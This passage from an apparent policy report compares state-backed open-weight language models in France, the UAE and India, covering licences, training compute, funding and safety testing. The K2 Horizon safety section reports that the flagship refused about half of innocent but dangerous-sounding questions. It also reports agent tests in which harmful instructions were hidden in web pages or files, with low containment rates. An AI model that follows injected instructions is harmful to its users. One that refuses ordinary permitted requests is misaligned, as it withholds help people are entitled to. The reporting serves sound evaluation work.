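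score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

The operator can, for instance, block everything above 0.8. A hospital with a chatbot for patients would want this, but someone planning an attack would leave it out.

Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive retraining, but Mistral could hardly use it against cyberattacks because it would have removed the skill that the company advertises. The main remaining barriers for a determined user who downloads the model are therefore the cost of the hardware and the expertise needed to run an attack, and the model reduces the need for expertise.

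### A licence against rival hosts

Large 4 comes under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified MIT licence with a mild restriction. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* explains that companies may use the model, change it and build commercial products with it, but that a company offering models as a service needs a separate commercial agreement with Mistral. For example, a bank can run Large 4 for its own staff without asking Mistral, but a cloud provider has to negotiate an agreement before charging the bank for access to the model.

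Amazon and Microsoft could host Large 3 without paying for the weights. Under the new clause, they would need Mistral's agreement to host Large 4, and Mistral can ask for a share of the revenue. Mistral AI's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) instead withheld its rights from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The new licence is more permissive for large manufacturers and banks, the customers Mistral most wants, but restricts hosts of any size.

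Some cases are unclear, such as when a firm sells accounting software with Large 4 built in and its customers use the model without quite buying access to it. Menow.fr advises companies not to assume that the same rules apply to building the model into their own tools and to selling access to it.

The clause also limits the promise that nobody can cut off access. An organisation with its own eight-chip server is safe from a shutdown, but any other organisation needs a host, which legally requires Mistral's permission and may lose it. The small organisations that Stock wanted to reach are the least likely to own such a server, so they would still depend on a supplier. If Mistral grants licences freely, they would have more suppliers to choose from than with a closed model.

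### Estimating the training compute

Mistral has released enough detail for a rough estimate of training compute. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* carries the company's statement that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Clubic rounds the number to 4,000 and says the training took two months. The calculation is:

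training compute ≈ chips × seconds × operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. A reasonable assumption is 30 to 40 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so 4,000 chips supply about 2.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds.

Chip speed makes the most difference. At the numerical precision developers commonly use for training, each Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, compared with roughly 10^15 for a chip from Nvidia's previous generation.

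| Assumed speed per chip | At 30% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second (previous generation) | 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second (Blackwell) | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Mistral used Blackwell chips, so the lower row applies. It puts Large 4 above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With 3,800 chips instead of 4,000, the range is about 1.5 to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would fall below the threshold only if utilisation was under about a fifth. This estimate is based on press figures, and Mistral has not confirmed it.

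By the rule of thumb based on tokens, a model with 52 billion active parameters would need about 32 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 50 trillion to reach 1.6 × 10^25. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on 10 trillion, which gives some reason for caution. Mistral may well have used several times as many, since Large 4 learned from images as well as text and from more than 160 languages. But the chips may also have been idle more often than the estimate assumes, a common problem with mixture-of-experts models. On the other hand, reinforcement learning was still running when the preview opened, so the two months may leave out some of the compute. The total was probably above 10^25 FLOP, though perhaps not by much.

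Large 4 was a big step up for Mistral. The company trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which together have about a third of the top speed of the newer cluster. The newer cluster draws 10 megawatts, according to Nolan, a hundredth of the capacity that Mistral wants by 2029. *Mistral Large 3.0*, part of Mistral's legal documentation, classes Large 3 as an ordinary general-purpose model. News.at could not tell from the company's documents how Mistral classes Large 4.

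## United Arab Emirates: the Falcon and K2 models

In the UAE, state institutions build the national models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models, and the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a university, makes the K2 models. Both are in Abu Dhabi. Neither needs to earn money from its models, so neither has had to choose, as Mistral has, between giving its best model away and selling it.

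### Who funds and directs the work

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president. Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive. According to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, the institute aims to turn research into systems that government and industry can use, and to keep the resulting skills and intellectual property in the country.

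The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. Eric Xing, the university's president, founded the institute. The institute opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI (2026). The university also works directly for the government and is training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents.

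The technology company G42 launched the K2 Think models with MBZUAI. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft bought a minority stake in the company for $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 has published its own safety framework, and TII signed the Seoul commitments.

### Falcon gets smaller

TII published its first Falcon models in 2023 and described them in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). The largest, Falcon 180B, had 180 billion parameters. Later models have been much smaller, with 11 billion parameters in Falcon 2 (2024) and 34 billion in the largest Falcon H1 model (2025). In January 2026, TII released the Arabic version of H1, in sizes from 3 to 34 billion parameters, and Falcon H1R, a version with 7 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering.

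The small sizes are deliberate. Basma El Amel Boussaha, who leads TII's work on Arabic, told a Dubai library conference that the institute wants models that run on the machines companies and governments already have, so that they can keep their data in-house, according to Al Bayan's *«قمة دبي الدولية للمكتبات» تناقش تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واللغة العربية*.

Falcon H1's design also saves computing power. Most language models are transformers, which compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Another design, Mamba, updates a fixed-size summary with each token. Doubling the document's length only doubles the work, but the summary can lose details. Falcon H1 combines the two designs. The Arabic models can take in 256,000 tokens at once, enough for a long legal contract.

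TII says its Arabic models lead their field. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports TII's claim that the 34-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each about twice its size, on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. But that leaderboard is a doubtful measure, because it scores a model by the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, whereas models that reason at length write out an answer. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a rival family of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, also found errors in several widely used Arabic tests. One answer key gave NATO 15 members, although it has 32. The Jais team has an interest in discrediting the leaderboard TII cites, but it published the questions it removed, so anyone can check them.

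Falcon H1 came first in Counterpoint Research's sovereign AI ranking for early 2026, which scored government ownership, whether the developer built the model from the ground up, depth in the local language and mass use. These criteria strongly favour a state institute with an Arabic model. The score for use has more substance, since TAMM, a government services app, runs on Falcon H1.

In October 2026 TII added Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, along with a speech recogniser and a tool that reads Arabic documents. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, and beat the other open models in the comparison, according to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026). Few foreign developers would spend money on a dialect with so few speakers, so the national programme is providing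 something the market probably wouldn't.

Falcon's licences come with conditions. TII released Falcon 2 under its own licence, which *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes as permissive and based on Apache 2.0, with an added acceptable use policy. Apache 2.0 itself doesn't restrict what people use a model for. TII released Falcon H1R under another of its own licences, the Falcon TII License, though TII (2026) calls the model open source.

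### K2 Think: a national model on a Chinese base

In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, IFM's first well-known model. It has 32 billion parameters and is based on Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025) presented K2 Think as a bid to put the UAE at the forefront of the AI race.

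According to *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the team chose a model of that size because it allows quick experiments and runs on hardware that researchers and even consumers own. Alibaba had also not trained the model to reason at length, so the team could attribute any gain in reasoning to its own methods.

The team first trained Qwen on a public collection of worked solutions, which raised its score on a 2024 American maths competition to about 79 per cent. It then applied reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check, but this raised the score by only about 5 per cent. The same reinforcement learning raised the original Qwen's score by nearly 40 per cent, but left it well below that of the model first trained on worked solutions. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating those solutions.

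When K2 Think is asked a question, another model first writes a short plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and a separate model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. The published scores are for this whole system, so the downloaded weights alone should score somewhat lower. Cerebras, an American chip company, ran the public service at about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed. At that rate, a 32,000-token proof takes 16 seconds.

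Building on Alibaba's model is cheap because Alibaba had already paid for the main training run, but nobody in Abu Dhabi could inspect the data used in that run. MBZUAI now describes the K2 series as moving steadily towards full transparency, but progress has been uneven. The first K2 model, with 65 billion parameters, was already trained from scratch and published with its training history (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). K2 Think gave up some of that openness for speed. Cheng and colleagues describe K2 Think partly as practice for extending the institute's own models later.

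| Date | Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | K2 Think | 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) |
| December 2025 | K2-V2 | 70 billion | From scratch |
| January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | From scratch |
| November 2026 | Jais 3 | 0.9 to 375 billion | K2 Horizon |

The institute replaced the Chinese base within five months. It trained K2-V2 from scratch and released the full training history, according to *K2-V2* (2025), then built the second K2 Think on that model. WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) repeats MBZUAI's description of this version as the first fully sovereign reasoning model, trained only on data the institute had curated. The institute did not create all of that data, which included science questions from a collection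 published by Nvidia. Cerebras was again a launch partner.

### K2 Horizon: six models from scratch

IFM launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, on 3 September 2026. The smallest is meant for smartwatches and smart glasses, and the largest for company servers. The table combines IFM's figures with an estimate of training compute, based on the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter per token.

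| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Download size | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.2 GB | 0.03 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 10 GB | 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 18 GB | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 75 GB | 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 70 GB | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
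| 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 758 GB | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The model with 32 billion parameters took about twice as much compute as the flagship because it uses all its parameters for every token and IFM trained it on more text. The flagship is a mixture of experts that uses only about 24 billion of its 376 billion parameters per token. All six models together took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the low estimate for Mistral Large 4. Later training stages add around a tenth to that total.

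After the main run, IFM continued training on more carefully chosen data, including records of agents at work, and increased the amount of text the larger models can handle to 512,000 tokens. It then used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the flagship as specialists in fields such as search and the use of software tools, and merged their weights into one model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's technical report, ranks the merged model first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2. It trails mainly in expert-level science. These are IFM's own measurements, and *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of the release, found no independent ones the day after launch.

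K2 Horizon is fully open. IFM has published the weights, the training code and logs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Nearly everything is under Apache 2.0, without a use policy. For the later training stages, IFM offers the programs that produced the data, so an outsider can make similar data but probably not the same data.

On 3 September, Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, said that every model came with its weights, code and training data. The next day, Cornelißen found that the flagship's model card still listed the data, code and checkpoints as forthcoming, and that the linked datasets were not accessible. By November, the technical report had links to the data and all 380 checkpoints.

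Training from scratch does not remove every foreign influence. IFM copied the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3, though it used none of Qwen3's weights. About 10 trillion of the tokens in its training corpus are synthetic, meaning computer-generated, usually by other language models. A model that learns from such text can pick up the habits of the model that wrote it. Because the corpus is public, outsiders can at least look for these habits, which nobody could do with K2 Think.

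IFM, Cerebras and the UAE company Inception42 built the Jais 3 family by training the six K2 Horizon models further on Arabic, which raised their average Arabic scores by between 9 and 35 points. A model retrained on one language tends to forget other skills, so the team mixed in some of K2 Horizon's original training data. Someone adapting a model released without its training data cannot do that. Jais 3 is less open than K2 Horizon, because its release includes weights and checkpoints but only samples of its training data.

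### The reasons for openness

Xing argues that progress in AI depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology, and that it should be developed with the rest of the world rather than withheld from it. He links this to the UAE's decision to build AI rather than wait for it. Aaraj told Computer Weekly that "openness is central to building AI that delivers national and global value", and also mentioned transparency and collaboration.

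Some other official arguments support owning a model more than publishing it. In Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, Al Bannai says that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities. A closed model in a government data centre would give it the same freedom. Boussaha's argument about keeping data in-house does not require publication either, since TII could install private copies for its customers.

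Publication brings attention and staff. MBZUAI called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history and said that it cemented the UAE's leadership. IFM's executive director, Richard Morton, ties the work to the UAE's national AI strategy for 2031 and to building up research talent in Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*. Many researchers want to publish their work, and a young institute that competes with American companies for them can offer that more easily than higher pay. Recruitment as a motive is an inference, but it is consistent with IFM's having offices in Silicon Valley and Paris.

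The UAE also invests in closed models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to found, took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. The UAE is developing a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with the United States (Combs, 2026, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*), five times the capacity Mistral hopes to reach by 2029. G42 agreed in 2025 to build a first cluster there for OpenAI. The state thus funds open models while holding a share in a company that sells access to closed ones. The two policies are compatible, since the closed models are stronger and the open ones would still be available if the UAE lost access to the closed ones.

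### Safety testing

TII's launch announcement for Falcon H1R highlighted results in maths, coding, reasoning and speed. Computer Weekly lists community testing as one benefit of releasing Falcon openly, but that testing happens after the model is public. IFM has published far more detail about the safety of K2 Horizon, and some of it is unflattering.

The institute first tested the six models as chatbots. Each answered the same 16,458 questions, from 88 sets of harmful, misleading or innocent requests, and an OpenAI model graded the replies. The flagship scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful requests, and even the smallest scored 0.873. The lowest score for direct harm was 0.76, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The flagship also refused about half of the innocent questions in two sets designed to sound dangerous.

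K2-V2 had the same overall average, 0.901, but it was better at resisting attempts to get round its refusals (0.967 against 0.918) and declined many more innocent requests. IFM warns against using the overall average to judge which model is safer.

Four extra tests covered the UAE. One consisted of 200 hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5 per cent, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each refused 96 per cent. IFM suggests that the Chinese models missed the regional context. Another possible explanation is that the list of harms, drawn up by a state university, includes criticism that other countries allow. The gap of about seven requests is too small to show which explanation is right. K2 Horizon refused to answer 12 per cent of controversial questions about the country and gave fully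 neutral answers to 71 per cent, according to the OpenAI grader.

IFM then tested the models as agents with access to a browser, files and programming tools inside a sealed environment. The test included 254 harmful tasks and 57 legitimate ones. In some of the harmful tasks, the harmful instruction was in a web page or file that the agent read while doing legitimate work. The table compares the flagship's results with those of three Chinese models, in per cent.

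| Measure | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests refused in full | 58.2 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| All harmful tasks that ended without usable help | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Hidden-instruction tasks that ended without usable help | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

The flagship is better at recognising harmful language than harmful actions. It refused 84.3 per cent of explicit harmful requests in ordinary language, but only 30 per cent of harmful tasks involving files. GLM-5.2 refused 85 per cent of those tasks. Each model attempted each task once and the groups are small, with 40 tasks for hidden instructions, so a difference of a few points means little. The 32-billion-parameter model contained harm about as well as the flagship, but it completed only two-thirds of the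 legitimate tasks, so part of its apparent safety came from being unable to do the work.

IFM concludes that a person should approve an agent's consequential actions, and that unattended use "is not supported by these results at any size in the family". Yet the institute promoted K2 Horizon as the first fully open fleet of models for agents, and MBZUAI called the flagship ready for business use. The detailed safety results appeared in November, two months after the weights. According to research that the Jais team cites, users who adapt a model may unintentionally weaken its refusals. Publishing K2 Horizon's data and code makes such retraining easier.

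The tests are also a poor fit for an open model, because an attacker can download the weights and retrain them. The chat tests simulate an ordinary user typing into a chat window, and IFM says its scores are probably optimistic because nobody in the tests adapted to the model's replies. IFM excluded help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from both sets of tests. In cybersecurity, it measured whether K2 Horizon would refuse to help with an attack, not how much help a retrained copy could give.

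## India: the IndiaAI Mission, Sarvam and BharatGen

India supports its model builders mainly by subsidising their computing time. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, the government pays part of selected developers' chip rental costs. The two most prominent are Sarvam AI, an investor-backed start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a publicly funded university consortium led by IIT Bombay. Both let anyone download their models.

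### A pool of rented chips

In a 2026 white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Jain and Thakur put the mission's budget at ₹10,371.92 crore (₹103.7 billion, or about $1.1 billion at the 2026 exchange rate). About 44 per cent of it is for computing power. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and by December 2025 they offered more than 38,000 at a subsidised ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents. Universities, start-ups, students and government bodies can apply for access.

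IndiaAI, the unit of the electronics and IT ministry that runs the mission, selected developers of large models through a separate competition. It opened a call for proposals on 30 January 2025 and received 506, according to its *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. It chose Sarvam on 26 April, the start-ups Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI soon afterwards, and eight more teams in September. AI Tech Connect lists BharatGen among the 12 teams.

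The criteria in IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* cover the team's ability, its approach and timetable, the planned uses, and whether the project could grow and support itself financially, but not whether the model would be openly released.

### What the state gets in return

Selected teams receive grants or computing credits as they reach agreed milestones. The government may later invest more in exchange for shares, but only "on mutual consent and agreement", according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*.

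Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry, told applicants that developers could make money from their models while the government kept full freedom to use them for the public good (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). This arrangement lets the state use the models in its own services without requiring developers to publish weights. Jain and Thakur write that the models are "expected" to appear on AIKosh, the government's repository of datasets and models, which is weaker than a grant condition.

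Sarvam promised to publish amid some public pressure. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why start-ups with private money could publish their models while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised one stayed closed. Pratyush Kumar, a Sarvam co-founder, replied that the state was receiving equity in exchange for computing time. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* links the company's decision to the public pressure.

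PIB, the government's press office, credits Sarvam with ₹246.72 crore of financial and computing support, whereas Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips over six months. The smaller figure is 40 per cent of the larger, which matches the discount that Kumar says the mission gave. The larger figure is therefore probably the full price of using the chips, in which case Sarvam had to pay about ₹148 crore itself. The government's share went to the cloud companies.

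In June 2026 the government was set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the price new investors paid that month, ₹98.68 crore would buy less than that, about 0.7 per cent, so the taxpayer seems to have got reasonable terms. A stake that small would give the government no control over what Sarvam publishes.

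### A French base, then two models from scratch

On 23 May 2025, four weeks after its selection, Sarvam published Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA (2025) lists its architecture as Mistral Small. Sarvam had trained Mistral's open-weight model further for Indian languages. This was a sensible way to get a useful model quickly, but an awkward start for a company chosen to build India's own model. The mission's rules would have allowed it, since Singh had told applicants they could build on an existing open model if they convinced the expert panel. The subsidy probably contributed little to a model released so soon after the award.

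Sarvam presented its replacements, with nominal sizes of 30 and 105 billion parameters, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It trained both from scratch in India on the mission's chips. By March the weights were on AIKosh and Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 (Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026)). Sarvam no longer offers Sarvam-M through its API.

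BharatGen started with a smaller model, Param-1, which has 2.9 billion parameters and works in English and Hindi. Param2, which it also launched at the summit, has 17 billion parameters and covers English, Hindi and 21 other Indian languages. BharatGen says it built Param2 from scratch.

All three 2026 models are mixtures of experts. Their training compute figures in the table are estimates based on active parameters and training tokens, as for K2 Horizon.

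| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 trillion | 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Training even the largest of these models took less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's rules. Sarvam's allotment of 4,096 H100s, running at 30 per cent of top speed for six months, could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times what the main training runs of its two models needed. Experiments, synthetic training text and reinforcement learning must have used some of the difference, and Sarvam may not have had every chip for the whole period. Still, a shortage of subsidised chips does not seem to be the main reason the models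 are small.

### What the scores show

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* compares the larger model with others of similar size, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air from Z.ai. All the figures below are Sarvam's.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.6 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 |
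| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 |

On these numbers the model was competitive in its class but weaker at software. The rival models were already some months old by then, and Sarvam acknowledged that the newest models came from much larger clusters. The post also contains at least one error, as the 30B model's score on a maths competition is 88.3 in the text but 80.0 in the table.

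In Artificial Analysis' independent evaluation, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Sarvam 105B, Sarvam's first large model trained from scratch, scored 18 on the general index, and Sarvam 30B scored 12. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a Mistral model, scored 8.

Sarvam claims a clear lead in Indian languages, but it had to write the test itself. Its staff translated 110 English questions into 22 languages, writing each in both its native script and the Latin letters that people use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers, and Sarvam's 105B model won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average. Translated questions may miss what people in Assam or Tamil Nadu ask, and it is hard to know how well Gemini judges fluency in a language like Santali. Sarvam published the questions and prompts, so others can rerun the test with human judges.

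On 22 November 2026 Sarvam published the weights of Sarvam-105B-1711, an improved version of its 105B model. In Sarvam's own tests the model averaged 73.9 across eight conversational benchmarks, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0. Kanchwala notes in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that nobody had verified the results independently. ETV Bharat (2026) reports a price of ₹25 per million output tokens, which it converts to $0.15, less than a fifth of Google's $0.85. But at the exchange rate in June ₹25 was about $0.26, which is closer to a third of Google's price.

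### Does the source of money predict openness?

Sarvam is now a conventional venture-backed company. In June 2026 it raised $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million round, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The IT services company HCLTech led the round and took a 10.46 per cent stake, according to Business Standard's *Sovereign AI startup Sarvam raises $234 mn from HCLTech, Bessemer*. Sarvam's revenue in the financial year 2025–26 was ₹45.10 crore (VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech*), so the valuation was about 300 times its sales.

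BharatGen relies on public money, including from the Department of Science and Technology. AI Tech Connect reports that BharatGen's allocation under the mission is ₹988.6 crore, ten times Sarvam's subsidy. The figure is somewhat uncertain because AI Tech Connect is a minor site.

BharatGen is only modestly more open than Sarvam, despite its greater public funding. Both have published weights. Analytics Insight's *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* reports that BharatGen also promised documentation and its post-training workflows, the steps that turn a raw model into an assistant. That list does not include the main training data, and Sarvam did not release its in-house data, so neither developer's models count as fully open. Abu Dhabi's IFM, another public university project, did publish the main training data for K2 Horizon.

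Sarvam's recent releases suggest that it also has a commercial motive. In early November it launched a decision-making model that answers in 44 milliseconds, with open weights that companies can adapt and run on their own machines (Webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026)). Banks and insurers want that control, and Sarvam can sell them related services, much as Mistral does. Chopra's complaint shows that taxpayers' money matters too, but because critics could cite it against a private firm, not because of the contract's terms.

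### The case for open models in India

Language is the strongest reason, because India's constitution lists 22 languages and most have too few paying users to interest a foreign developer. Jain and Thakur favour a large general model that others can use to make smaller ones for farming, health, education or a single government department. Open weights let a state agency or a university make these smaller models without negotiating with the developer. BharatGen has used its technology to build specialised models for Ayurvedic medicine, finance and law.

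A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often splits a word in an Indian script into many more pieces than an English one. If a Hindi sentence takes three times as many tokens as its English equivalent, it costs three times as much to process. Sarvam says its tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open ones, with especially large savings in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. The 30B model can run on a laptop, and a 65-gigabyte version of 105B-1711 fits on a single workstation card. These small hardware requirements are an advantage for users with limited equipment, such as a district hospital with one server.

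Officials most often mention public services as a use for these models. IndiaAI selected Sarvam for a project that included a scheme called "2047: Citizen Connect", and BharatGen worked with the government of Maharashtra on an assistant called MahaGPT (Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages*). Supporters describe BharatGen as digital public infrastructure, a basic system that the state provides and anyone may build on.

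Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, called the American export order on Anthropic's models a "wake-up call" in Rediff's *Sarvam AI becomes unicorn with $234 million Series B funding* (2026). He concluded that India needs companies that understand the technology well enough to build it. His argument, like Al Bannai's in Abu Dhabi, supports owning a model more than publishing it.

### Too small, and too little used

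Param2 is the clearest example of the problem with size. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* describes "long-context understanding" of up to 4,096 tokens, which is perhaps 3,000 words in English and fewer in many Indian scripts. A land record or an insurance policy can easily be longer. TII's Arabic Falcon models can process more than 60 times as many tokens.

Use is harder to judge. BharatGen's Hugging Face page showed about 37,600 downloads for Param2 and 583 for the Ayurveda model, while gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million a month. On the government's own AIKosh, Param2 had 95 downloads by August 2026. Download counts leave out people who use a model through someone else's service, and a single state government could serve millions of people from one copy. But they do measure whether developers are building on the model, which is the main promise of open release.

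*From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, found that about 15 per cent of the mission's target had become working products ten months after the first selections. This measure is harsh because two-thirds of the teams joined only in September 2025.

The sharpest dispute began on 16 November 2026, when Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India. Most of the models were Chinese, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, and only one was Sarvam's own. Critics argue, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, that running a Chinese model in India does not make it Indian or give India any say in its development. Sarvam says it serves more than 450 billion tokens a day through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Kumar estimates that India uses a few trillion tokens a day, so this one Chinese model on Sarvam's machines may handle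 a tenth of the country's demand.

In Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar responded that the company had bought these chips privately, that the subsidy had paid only for training, and that many Indian firms need their data to stay in the country. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government agreed that nobody had misused its support. Sarvam probably did keep the subsidy separate from the chip purchase, although a subsidy for training also leaves a company with more money for everything else. A better answer to the critics is that Sarvam delivered the model it had promised.

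In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the questions about Sarvam legitimate but blame policy more than the company. They argue that India picks champions without building the wider industry those champions depend on. Sarvam's commercial choices fit that explanation, since a national developer that needs revenue will host DeepSeek if customers in India prefer it.

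### Safety testing

Sarvam has described its safety training but published little evidence of how well it worked. The company wrote an internal specification of how its models should behave and collected examples of general and India-specific risks. It then used automated red-teaming, in which software generates hostile prompts, to find requests that got past the model's safeguards. It paired these requests with safe answers and trained the models on them.

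This method is sound, but a hospital or ministry cannot learn from a description of it how often the model still fails. The tables in Sarvam's release post cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, but not refusals. The contents list of the model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, has entries for architecture, benchmarks and inference but none for safety. IFM's results for K2 Horizon, by comparison, showed which kinds of harmful request its models handled badly.

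BharatGen's descriptions of Param2 concentrate on languages, architecture and training. The consortium has also created tests such as BhashaBench, but these measure what a model knows about India. Jain and Thakur mention two tests of harm in Indian settings. One checks for bias against 85 Indian identity groups, and the other, SangrahaTox, tests models on culturally sensitive images and prompts. Either would be reasonable to run before releasing a model meant for public services.

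The state did not ask for much more. The call for proposals, which the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted, required commitments on fairness, bias, data protection and compliance with Indian law. These mainly address harm to users, but people could also use open weights to harm others. The government funds safety research separately, including through a call for stress-testing tools, and India's non-binding AI governance guidelines encourage developers to report red-teaming results.

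This issue will become more urgent if Sarvam's plans succeed. It intends to train its next large model for agents, coding and cybersecurity, and in October 2026 it signed an agreement with the headquarters that coordinates India's army, navy and air force (Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet*).

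## South Korea: a state competition to build a national model

South Korea makes its developers compete for support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build a national model, supplied them with chips and data, and planned to eliminate teams every six months until two remained. After two evaluations, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage were still competing. The Korean teams all have the same goal, whereas India's mission funds 12 teams with different plans.

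### Chips, data and a cut every six months

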